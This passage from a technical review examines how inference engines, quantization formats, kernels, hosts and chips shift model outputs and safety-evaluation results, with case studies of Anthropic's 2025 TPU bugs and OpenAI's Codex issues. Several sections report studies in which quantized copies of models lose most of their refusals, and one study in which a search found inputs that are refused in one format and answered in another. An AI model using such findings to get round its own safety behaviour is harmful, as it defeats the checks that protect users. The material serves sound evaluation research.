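Prefix caching saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt so the engine can reuse them when a later prompt begins the same way. The engine then processes only the rest of the new prompt, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. A model's answer can therefore depend on which prompts the engine processed earlier, even when it handles one request at a time. This matters for safety tests because their prompts often share a long system prompt. According to the paper, all the tested engines except LMDeploy and the reference library turn on prefix caching by default.

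CUDA graphs save time on NVIDIA GPUs by letting the engine record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it, instead of launching each operation separately. Turning them off didn't change SGLang's total score on GSM8K for either model, but it changed some of the tokens and logits. On GPQA, it changed scores by up to 1.52 points, or three questions.

Ties between tokens are another cause. In FP16, neighboring numbers between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart, so two tokens with nearly equal logits can be stored with the same value. PyTorch then picks the token with the lower ID. LMDeploy searches for the highest logit with parallel threads, and their timing determines which tied token it picks. When the researchers made LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score fell by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

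Prefix caching had an equally large effect in one case. Turning it off in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points, a net change of seven questions out of 198. A change of that size could easily arise by chance once a reasoning model's answers have diverged. Turning it off in llama.cpp lowered the score by 0.51 points, or one question. Unlike the corrections to the start token and the penalty, none of these changes consistently raised or lowered scores. No setting is the correct one, so an evaluator can only choose one and record it.

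An engine can also contain a bug that makes answers worse without causing an error message. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such bugs by comparing an engine's intermediate values with those of a trusted reference and finding the component where they start to differ. On 17 known bugs from vLLM and SGLang, the tool's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, and each case cost about $30. It also found four new bugs, which the engines' developers confirmed.

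Pape and colleagues made a similar layer-by-layer comparison and found no single layer where the engines diverged. Small differences built up across the layers until the most probable token changed. This pattern fits rounding better than a bug in one component. An evaluator who finds an unexpected gap between two platforms could use the same check to decide whether to report a bug or accept the difference as drift.

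### The same engine on two GPUs

The researchers repeated the GSM8K test on NVIDIA's L40, which uses the Ada architecture rather than the H100's Hopper. For the DeepSeek model, the spread between engines was 17.2 points, compared with 16.6 on the H100. They conclude that the differences come from software rather than from specific GPU architectures.

The L40 results show that the large gaps between engines aren't specific to the H100. This is unsurprising for the two defaults, because an extra token or a repetition penalty would be present on any chip. But a similar spread on both GPUs doesn't rule out a GPU effect, since all the engines could score five points lower on one GPU without changing the spread. Measuring that effect requires comparing each engine's scores on one GPU with its own scores on the other.

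| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, H100 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 84.15% | 84.00% | 78.24% | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 84.53% | 84.76% | 73.54% | 73.31% |
| Ollama | 74.30% | 73.31% | 61.87% | 61.71% |
| SGLang | 84.23% | 83.62% | 78.24% | 78.92% |
| vLLM | 83.85% | 84.08% | 78.32% | 78.54% |

Changing the GPU moved these scores by at most 0.99 points, or 13 problems. The DeepSeek model's score with transformers, for example, fell from 78.47% to 78.01%. Ollama's defaults had a far larger effect, so the researchers are right about the largest gaps.

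They are wrong about the smaller differences. For the DeepSeek model, the four engines that add no extra token or penalty by default (counting transformers) scored within 0.23 points of each other on the H100 and within 0.91 on the L40. Moving these engines from one GPU to the other changed their scores by 0 to 0.68 points. When engines with those defaults are excluded, the GPU seems to matter about as much as the engine. The order of the engines also changed, with SGLang scoring slightly below transformers on the H100 but highest of all on the L40.

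The number of answers that changed is also at least as large as the net change in score, and may be larger. The DeepSeek model scored 78.24% with llama.cpp on both GPUs, but Pape and colleagues warn that an unchanged total doesn't mean unchanged answers. They also list hardware changes among the sources of variation that their main experiment doesn't capture. The jailbreak results cover only the H100, so the study doesn't show how much changing the GPU alone would affect an attack success rate.

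### How often papers name the engine

Readers can easily check an engine's defaults if a paper names the engine. To find out how often papers name it, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at five major conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search and a language model to pick out 9,018 papers whose authors had run open-weight text models themselves.

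Three-quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page, and 6,098 linked directly to a GitHub repository. Of those repositories, 3,860 listed the software that the code needs, 1,778 contained code but no such list, and 460 were deleted, were empty or contained only documentation. So about 43% of all the papers came with a repository that had such a list. Even these lists may leave out version numbers, and someone who installs the software later could then get a different version of the engine.

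Of the 2,257 papers without any code, 820 (36%) named the engine in the text, as did 39% of the 460 with unusable repositories. The remaining 1,717 papers, 19% of the total, had neither usable code nor a named engine, so nobody could reconstruct their setup without asking the authors.

Pape and colleagues call the engine "largely undocumented", which is somewhat stronger than these figures support. They don't report how many of the papers with working code also named the engine in the text, so the overall rate of disclosure is unknown. The counts also depend on a language model's classification of each paper. In manual checks of 50 papers per stage, the researchers agreed with 88% of its decisions about relevance, 96% about links to code and 94% about engines. The survey covers machine-learning research in general, and safety evaluations may be better or worse documented. It also didn't assess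 whether papers named the GPU.

### What to report about the platform

The researchers recommend that anyone running a model on their own machines report the engine, the hardware and the settings that affect the output. The list below follows their advice and adds details that mattered in the studies described earlier.

- **Model:** the exact file and its number format. Two files with the same model name may contain differently rounded weights.
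- **Engine:** its name and version, preferably with a container or a list of exact software versions that others can install.
- **Hardware:** the type of accelerator, as the researchers advise, and also the number of accelerators and how the engine divided the model among them.
- **Input:** how the evaluator applied the chat template, along with the tokens that reached the model.
- **Decoding:** every parameter, including those left at their defaults. "Temperature 0" doesn't tell a reader that a repetition penalty was active.
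- **Optimizations:** prefix caching, CUDA graphs, the attention kernel, the batch size and any deterministic mode.
- **Grader:** the model, version and settings, and its own platform if the evaluator ran it locally.
- **Results:** the label for each test item as well as the total. With these labels, a reader could have worked out how many verdicts changed between vLLM and Ollama in the jailbreak test.

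Evaluators who use a hosted model can't see most of this. The researchers advise them to record the provider, the exact model name, the date, all request settings and any identifier the provider gives for its current system. They should repeat important tests, because the provider can change the hardware or software without notice. If they use a service that forwards each request to one of several providers, they should also record which provider answered each request and whether the service could switch to another model after a failure.

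When a study compares its results with those of an earlier paper that doesn't name its engine, Pape and colleagues advise rerunning both models on the same engine. They also want variation between repeated runs reported separately from differences between engines. Where possible, benchmark organizers should test models with both a reference library and a fast engine and publish the difference. For a safety test, this would show whether a model that passes with one engine fails with another.

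## Number formats that differ between chips

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, every engine loaded the same FP16 weights. An evaluator who moves a model to another chip can't always keep the same format, because chips differ in the formats their matrix units can multiply. NVIDIA's A100 supports BF16 and 8-bit integers (INT8), but not 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), which NVIDIA added with the H100. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI350X can also multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers. If a developer releases a model in FP8, someone with A100s has to convert the weights to another format or have the engine unpack them to BF16 before each multiplication.

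Memory is the other common reason. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 GB in BF16, 70 GB in an 8-bit format and 35 GB in a 4-bit one, so a single 80 GB chip can't hold the BF16 version. Phones and laptops have far less memory. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that these devices usually run 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated, and that a third party often makes the copy with a single command.

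### Rounding four weights by hand

Quantization stores each weight as a small whole number. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that subtracts an offset from the weight, divides the result by a step size called the scale, and rounds to the nearest whole number. To use the weight, the engine multiplies the stored number by the scale and adds the offset back.

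The table shows this for four made-up weights with an offset of zero. A signed 4-bit number ranges from −8 to 7, so a scale of 0.1 fits the largest weight, 0.70. A signed 8-bit number goes up to 127, which allows a finer scale of about 0.0055.

| Original weight | Stored in 4 bits | Recovered from 4 bits | Stored in 8 bits | Recovered from 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 127 | 0.7000 |
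| 0.31 | 3 | 0.30 | 56 | 0.3087 |
| −0.12 | −1 | −0.10 | −22 | −0.1213 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 7 | 0.0386 |

If all four inputs to this layer are 1, the output is the sum of the weights. That sum is 0.93 with the original weights, about 0.926 with the 8-bit weights and 0.90 with the 4-bit weights. The 3% error from the 4-bit weights is much larger than the differences of a few millionths that remained between GPUs under LayerCast. Computing in FP32 doesn't remove this error, because the stored weights have changed.

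The largest weight determines the scale. If the first weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would have to be 1.0 and the other three weights would become zero. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, uses groups of 64 weights by default. At that size, the scale and offset add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, it uses 5 bits.

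The simplest quantization method rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Two popular alternatives, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose the stored values. Two copies of a model labeled "4-bit" can therefore contain quite different weights. Some formats also quantize activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer.

### Refusals before and after quantization

Researchers have worried about the effect on safety since at least 2024, when *Decoding Compressed Trust* appeared. Kadadekar cites it for the finding that compression can change safety behavior without affecting ordinary task scores.

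Wee and colleagues quantized both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured accuracy on SafetyBench, which mainly tests whether a model recognizes unsafe content, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% in FP16 and 37.5% after simple rounding, but the rounding had broken the model in general, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 7 to 118. With OSTQuant, the best of the existing methods they tested, the model still worked and scored 57.5%.

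They argue that existing methods preserve general ability better than safety. The OSTQuant results support this for two of the three models in their main comparison. Safety accuracy fell by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while average accuracy on eleven general tasks fell by 2.7. For Qwen2-7B, the drops were 2.9 and 1.7 points. For Llama 2 7B, safety accuracy fell less than general accuracy (1.1 points against 2.2).

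The researchers' own method adjusts the model before rounding, using two reference models. It pulls the quantized model's probabilities toward those of the safety-trained model and pushes them away from those of the model before safety training. The push applies only to the 500 tokens on which the two references disagree most. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 60.1%, 2.6 points above OSTQuant, but the other two models gained only 0.8 and 0.3 points. The larger gain may be partly luck, because the researchers compared several settings for Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, and neighboring settings scored between 58.1% and 59.7%.

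Refusal rates can change much more. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the largest change in refusal rate for each format, with refusals labeled by a language model. Formats whose names begin with Q are from llama.cpp, and the number after the Q is roughly the number of bits per weight.

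| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

Refusal rates barely changed in llama.cpp's formats of 4 bits or more, while some AWQ and GPTQ copies lost most of their refusals. In ten combinations, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points on the study's direct safety test while the text quality score stayed about the same or improved. A developer who checked only quality would have approved these copies. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled a large sample of the answers, none of the ten cases changed.

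An engine can also quantize the cache that holds data about earlier tokens, without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 520 harmful requests for models with at least 7 billion parameters. An 8-bit cache changed the rates by less than one percentage point. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 8.1%.

A 4-bit cache had a less visible effect on Mistral-7B. The refusal rate fell only slightly, from 63.1% to 61.9%, but the model answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. That is about 50 requests, so about 44 others must have changed from compliance to refusal. An evaluator who compared only the refusal rates would have missed more than 90 changed verdicts.

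These studies used fixed sets of prompts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, instead had a program search for inputs that a model refuses in one format and answers in another. The search usually succeeded, even between BF16 and FP16. The result proves that such inputs exist for the models tested, but not that users would come across them by accident.

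### The same number of bits, opposite effects

Kaya's study helps explain why results vary so much between models and formats. It compares BF16, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and mostly MLX. One test used jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply. The other supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and measured whether the model continued it. The table shows how much the rate of compliance or harmful output changed with MLX's default 4-bit format.

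| Model | Model begins its own reply (points) | Compliant beginning supplied (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

Only the changes of −10.3 and +6.2 points were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the 6.2-point increase is uncertain. A language model labeled the replies for the table, and when Kaya labeled a sample of them by hand, the estimate rose to 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and Kaya and the language model labeled these differently.

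The 4-bit copy of Llama complied less often, but it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

The 8-bit copies changed the label on 3% to 10% of prompts in the test with a supplied beginning, but the changes nearly canceled out, and no total moved by more than 1.2 points. These copies therefore reach the first section's level of similar scores, but not identical verdicts. Repeated runs of the same BF16 weights produced identical text, so the label changes came from the number format.

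Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. In the example above, 4-bit rounding changed the four weights by 0, −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04. A shuffled version of the model applies the same errors to different weights, and a mirrored version reverses their signs, so that 0.31 becomes 0.32 instead of 0.30. Shuffled and random errors raised compliance in some versions and lowered it in others, with average changes close to zero. Mirrored errors moved compliance in the opposite direction from the real errors in both models, although neither result was significant on its own.

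This suggests that the effect depends on exactly which weights are rounded up and which are rounded down, and another quantization program will round them differently. For Qwen2.5-3B, MLX's format with groups of 32 and llama.cpp's Q4_K_M both use 5.0 bits per weight. The MLX format raised harmful output by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M lowered it by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points.

It may also explain why the two studies disagree about GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's copy refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied 5 points less often. The prompts also differed, which may account for part of the disagreement. Nothing that Kaya measured predicted which copies would change. A version of Llama with only half the rounding error was 5.8 points less compliant, although its predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed. The practical advice is to use 8 bits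 where memory allows and otherwise to test each copy against its original.

### Separating the format from the chip

These studies measure the effect of changing a model's weights, and none of them compares chips. Any chip that loads the same file would use the same changed weights. Suppose an evaluator tests a BF16 model on an H100, then tests a 4-bit copy on a laptop and finds that compliance is 10 points lower. The evaluator used the 4-bit copy because the laptop has limited memory, but the laptop's arithmetic may have nothing to do with the result.

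A third run can separate the two effects:

1. Run the original model on the first chip.
2. Run the quantized copy on the first chip. Any difference from step 1 comes from the format.
3. Run the same quantized copy on the second chip. Any difference from step 2 comes from the new platform.

The first chip doesn't need native support for the format if only the weights are quantized. Kaya unpacked the 4-bit weights into an ordinary BF16 model, which closely reproduced both significant changes (−10.7 points instead of −10.3, and +4.8 instead of +6.2). Formats that also quantize activations are harder to imitate because the engine rounds the activations while the model runs.

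### Two kernels for one format

Step 3 can still change more than the chip, because the engine may pick a different kernel for the same format. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) tested whether the choice of kernel matters by running Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B in vLLM on a single NVIDIA RTX 4090 and switching between two INT8 kernels, CUTLASS and Triton.

INT8 results can differ between kernels in the final scaling and rounding step. The kernel first multiplies whole numbers and adds the products in a 32-bit integer, which is large enough to hold the total exactly for these models, so the order of addition can't matter. It then multiplies the total by two scales, one for the activations and one for the weights, and rounds the result to BF16.

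A calculation that keeps only two significant digits shows how. Take a total of 33 and scales of 0.35 and 0.45:

- One kernel multiplies the total by each scale in turn. 33 × 0.35 = 11.55, which rounds to 12, and 12 × 0.45 = 5.4.
- Another multiplies the scales first. 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.1575, which rounds to 0.16, and 33 × 0.16 = 5.28, which rounds to 5.3.

When Chen gave both kernels identical inputs from the real models, only about five in a million output numbers differed, and never by more than one BF16 step. But the small model's complete answers differed on all 64 prompts in the largest test. Given the same preceding text, the two kernels led to different token choices at 4.7% of positions, mostly where the decision margin was small. Even with a single kernel, reading a text in one pass instead of generating it token by token changed 8.6% of the choices.

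To confirm the cause, Chen rounded every weight scale to a power of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so the result normally needs no rounding. With this change, both kernels produced identical answers on all prompts tested (8 for the small model and 16 for the large one). The change is a diagnostic test rather than a recommended fix, because it alters the model and nobody has measured its effect on accuracy. The study didn't test safety.

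Results can differ more between FP8 kernels than between INT8 kernels because FP8 kernels add floating-point numbers. In a test with random inputs, two FP8 kernels gave different results for 8% of outputs when each sum had 512 products, and for 53% when each had 32,768. INT8 isn't exact on every chip either. Chen cites Intel documentation showing that some older Intel processors add pairs of INT8 products in 16 bits, which can cut off large values. A report that a model ran "in INT8" or "in FP8" therefore doesn't fully specify the calculation.

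### Open-weight models on other people's servers

Many evaluators pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them, often through a routing service such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of several hosts. The host may not disclose which chip or number format it uses. *The Silent Hyperparameter* surveyed 200 inference engines, and the 51 that were hosted platforms all had closed source code.

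Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how much answers vary under these conditions. They sent sentences from British party manifestos to eight models on 33 hosts through OpenRouter and asked them to label each sentence's ideology 100 times. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature 0.

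For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred within individual hosts, so using a single host would not have removed most of it. Varying batch sizes or a mix of chips within a host could cause this, but an outsider can't tell which. The task was political labeling, so these rates don't show how often refusals would change.

Differences between hosts have already undermined one safety result. A July 2026 LessWrong forum post, *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your ...*, describes a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Arun Jose, which reported that reasoning models sometimes write illegible chains of thought. When another researcher repeated the tests, legibility and ability differed sharply between hosts that apparently all used FP8. Jose conceded that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't adequately support some of its claims. Since the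 format was apparently the same, the cause was probably something else in the hosts' setups, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was the chip, the kernel or an engine setting.

A host's price does not reliably indicate which number format it uses. The post reports that for Llama 3.3 70B, which its developer released in BF16, the most expensive and the cheapest hosts both used FP8, while one priced in between used BF16.

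*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows how an evaluator can limit the problem. For each of two open-weight models, the researchers chose two hosts, turned off automatic switching, and ran every scenario ten times on each host. They checked the records to confirm which host had answered and reported the results for each host both separately and combined. This design can reveal a difference between hosts, but it can't show whether hardware caused it.

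To tell whether a chip changed a result, evaluators have to run the model on hardware they control, which can be rented, and keep the weights, number format and software the same.

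## Claude served on three hardware platforms

Outsiders rarely learn why a hosted model's answers get worse, but Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why Claude's did. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs. It sells access through its own Claude API and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

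Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for these platforms, so that users get answers of the same quality whichever platform handles their request. This goal is looser than identical text and closest to the fourth level of agreement in the first section, where total scores match within a margin. Anthropic doesn't state the margin or the tests it uses.

In early August 2025 some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. At first Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. As the complaints became more frequent, the company investigated and found three bugs that overlapped in time.

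### Two faults on TPUs and one in routing

| Bug | Where it occurred | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | TPU servers of the Claude API | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25–28 | Not published |
| | | Sonnet 4 | August 25 – September 2 | Not published |
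| Faulty token selection | TPU compiler, on the Claude API | Haiku 3.5 (confirmed) | August 25 or 26 – September 4 | Not published |
| | | Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests (suspected) | Rolled back on Opus 3 on September 12 | Not published |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers, and it doesn't link the error to a particular chip. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On the cloud services, the error affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI.

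A wrong setting on TPU servers caused the corrupted output. An optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice that gives the period for Opus 4.1 as 17:30 UTC on August 25 to 02:00 UTC on August 28.

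The two TPU faults did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.1 through the Claude API on August 26 may therefore have recorded corrupted answers, while the same test on Bedrock that day would have avoided them. Anyone with old results for these models can check the test dates against the table.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The faulty token selection began with inconsistent rounding. Claude normally samples tokens at random after removing the least likely candidates. This method, called top-p sampling, keeps tokens in order from the most probable until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Ranking the tokens is complicated on TPUs because Anthropic divides each model among tens of chips or more, and each chip holds only some of the probabilities.

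Anthropic describes the following sequence of events:

1. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. They added a workaround.
2. In August 2025 they found the cause. The models computed probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles these operations works in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, had converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were now working at different precisions and sometimes disagreed.
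3. On August 26 they deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
4. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. An operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens, sometimes returned completely wrong results. This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A made-up example shows how the mismatch in step 2 can remove a token. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4012, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation finds the highest probability in FP32 and another keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high, the most probable token is removed because 0.4004 is less than 0.4012. The compiler was working as designed, since a default setting allows it to use extra precision. The extra precision caused the error because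 only part of the program used it.

The second fault was a true compiler bug. Approximate top-k divides the list of tokens into buckets, keeps the highest value in each bucket and sorts those values. It can miss a token that shares a bucket with a more probable one. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains that the program chooses enough buckets to find a given share of the true top tokens on average. The default target in JAX, Google's framework for writing such programs, is 95%. The most probable token always has the highest value in its bucket, so the method should never miss it, but the compiled version sometimes did.

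The next table uses invented probabilities for the token that follows "The capital of France is", with a top-p threshold of 0.99.

| Token | Model's probability | Chance of selection, working correctly | Chance of selection, top token dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 90.9% | 0% |
| the | 6% | 6.1% | 60% |
| a | 3% | 3.0% | 30% |
| located | 1% | 0% | 10% |

When the program works correctly, the first three tokens add up to 99%, so it removes "located" and scales up the others slightly. If it loses "Paris", the remaining tokens add up to 10%, and it scales each of them up tenfold. "Located", which top-p sampling should have excluded, now has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen. At temperature 0, the program would choose "the" whenever it lost "Paris".

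Ordinary rounding differences change which token ranks first only when the top candidates are nearly tied, but "Paris" leads "the" by 2.7 nats, more than 40 times the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between NVIDIA GPUs in BF16. A fault like this can change an answer that would be the same on every correctly working chip.

The same line of code can run different algorithms on different chips. According to JAX's source code, approximate top-k has an optimized version only for TPUs, and other chips sort the whole list instead. When Anthropic's engineers ran their test case on a CPU, the results were correct. On TPUs, the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one run and fail on the next.

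### Why the company's checks missed the problem

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the model themselves and release each change to a small group first. These checks didn't reveal the degradation users were reporting. Anthropic doesn't give separate results for the safety evaluations, and it doesn't report any change in refusals or other safety behavior.

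One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the example above, a model that has written "the" instead of "Paris" can continue with "city of Paris". A grader that looks only for the right city would mark both answers correct.

The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, about four prompts in a 500-prompt test run through the faulty system would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had gone from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points. At the peak of 16%, about 80 prompts would have gone to the wrong servers, and the effect would have been much easier to notice.

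A test on separate servers would have missed the routing error, because the model itself was working. A small trial release could also miss the top-k fault if its traffic never produced the batch sizes that triggered it. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened, but its trial groups presumably had less traffic than the full service.

The routing was also "sticky", so later messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. Most users had no misrouted messages, while some had many. In a safety test with long conversations, one assignment to the wrong server could affect a whole conversation, so evaluators shouldn't treat answers from the same conversation as independent samples.

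The cause was hard to find even after users complained. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and complaints rose sharply after the August 29 load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

### What Anthropic changed

The engineers replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which they found was no longer as slow as it once was. They also moved some other operations to FP32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Anthropic warns that the exact version may slightly change which tokens are included near the top-p threshold. Evaluations of the same model before and after the repair may therefore differ slightly even if the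 bug affected neither.

The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It added a test to its deployment process to detect unexpected characters, such as Thai in an English answer.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) collects reactions from other engineers. Mike Hearn criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a single component. He noted that Anthropic's test case for the compiler bug only printed its output and that most of the remedies were more evaluations. His criticism is reasonable for top-k, because a program can quickly check the result against a known right answer, while a benchmark detects the error only if it changes enough final answers. But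 a unit test could also have missed a fault that depended on the batch size and the surrounding operations.

### Testing a compiler against a simple reference

Roune, who led software development for Google's TPUv3, discusses the incident in the essay *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*. He considers XLA's test suite the most comprehensive of any machine-learning compiler, and says approximate top-k was a new operation that evidently needed more testing. He ranks intermittent faults that give wrong results without an error message as the worst kind of software fault, because they can pass every test before release and then go unnoticed for a long time.

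One of his recommendations is a reference backend, a second implementation of every operation, written to run on an ordinary CPU. It should be simple enough for engineers to trust its results, even though that makes it slow. A test runs each operation on both the accelerator and the CPU and compares the outputs, with some tolerance because the two may add numbers in different orders. Dropping a token that had a 90% probability would change the output by far more than any reasonable tolerance.

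Roune also suggests running the tests twice every night with no change to the code and checking that the outputs are bitwise identical. This can reveal intermittent faults, but it would miss a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time. The comparison with a reference would catch that kind.

For errors that appear only in a complete model, Roune describes the Isolator, a tool the XLA team built while he was there. It splits the model into separate operations, or small groups that the compiler has merged, and compares each with the reference. Ekka, the inference-engine debugging tool described earlier, makes a similar comparison. The Isolator might not have found the top-k fault, because taking the operation out of the model also removes the neighboring operations that influenced it. Testing the whole model would keep those neighbors in place. Roune recommends running whole-model tests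 nightly because they take too long to run before every code change.

He also recommends assertions, which are checks that stop a program when something happens that should be impossible. An assertion here could confirm that the most probable token is still on the list of candidates. In a safety evaluation, a crash is better than a wrong answer because the evaluator knows to repeat the test.

Roune speculates that the bug could have led to dangerous medical advice, and that a fault flipping the sign of a number could make a model behave maliciously. He gives no evidence that either has happened.

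### Similar reports from OpenAI

OpenAI has described two cases in which hardware or its configuration played a part. In one, ChatGPT began to produce sequences of words that made no sense on February 20, 2024. OpenAI (2024) traced this to an optimization that caused kernels to give wrong results "in certain GPU configurations". As described, the fault resembles Anthropic's top-k fault in that it occurred while the system was choosing tokens and only on some setups. But the errors were obvious without a benchmark.

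The second case is closer to what an evaluator might face. In autumn 2025, more users complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team's investigation found several smaller causes and no single large one.

One of these was hardware. The team trained statistical models to test whether users were more likely to stop using Codex after requests with certain features, including the hardware, server cluster, software version and time of day. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware in its fleet, found "slight performance issues" on some older machines and removed those machines. The user data gave some support to this finding but would be weak evidence alone, because older machines might serve different users or run at busier times. The evaluations avoided this problem by testing each hardware type directly.

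Tibo doesn't say which older hardware was involved, how large the difference was or which tests revealed it. The cause could have been the chips' arithmetic, older software or worn-out parts. Removing the machines solved the problem for users but didn't identify the cause, so other evaluators can't tell whether to expect the same difference from chips of that type.

The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom is almost the same as the stray Thai words in Claude's answers, but the cause was the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose, and Tibo doesn't connect it to any type of hardware. A strange symptom on one platform is therefore a reason to investigate the chip, but it doesn't prove that the chip caused it.

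Several of the team's methods would also help with safety evaluations:

- A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad answer to the exact hardware that produced it.
- All OpenAI employees switched to the same setup as outside users, so that they would encounter the same faults.
- Engineers removed more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of possible causes.
- They compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, and concluded that these made no difference to performance.

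### When the hardware is not the cause

In spring 2026 users again complained about Claude, mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a pattern much like the previous summer's. Different groups of users had different problems at different times, and the company's evaluations didn't reproduce them at first. This time the API and the systems that run the models were working normally.

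The company had changed three things in its products. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing with the usual evaluations had shown no harm from that instruction. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

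An evaluator who had tested Claude Code before and after these changes could easily have blamed the worse results on a different chip. Sending a fixed set of requests directly to the API on both dates would have helped separate the causes, because the changes did not affect the API. If the API results had stayed the same while Claude Code's got worse, the evaluator would have known to look at the product first.

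## Safety monitors and graders moved to another chip

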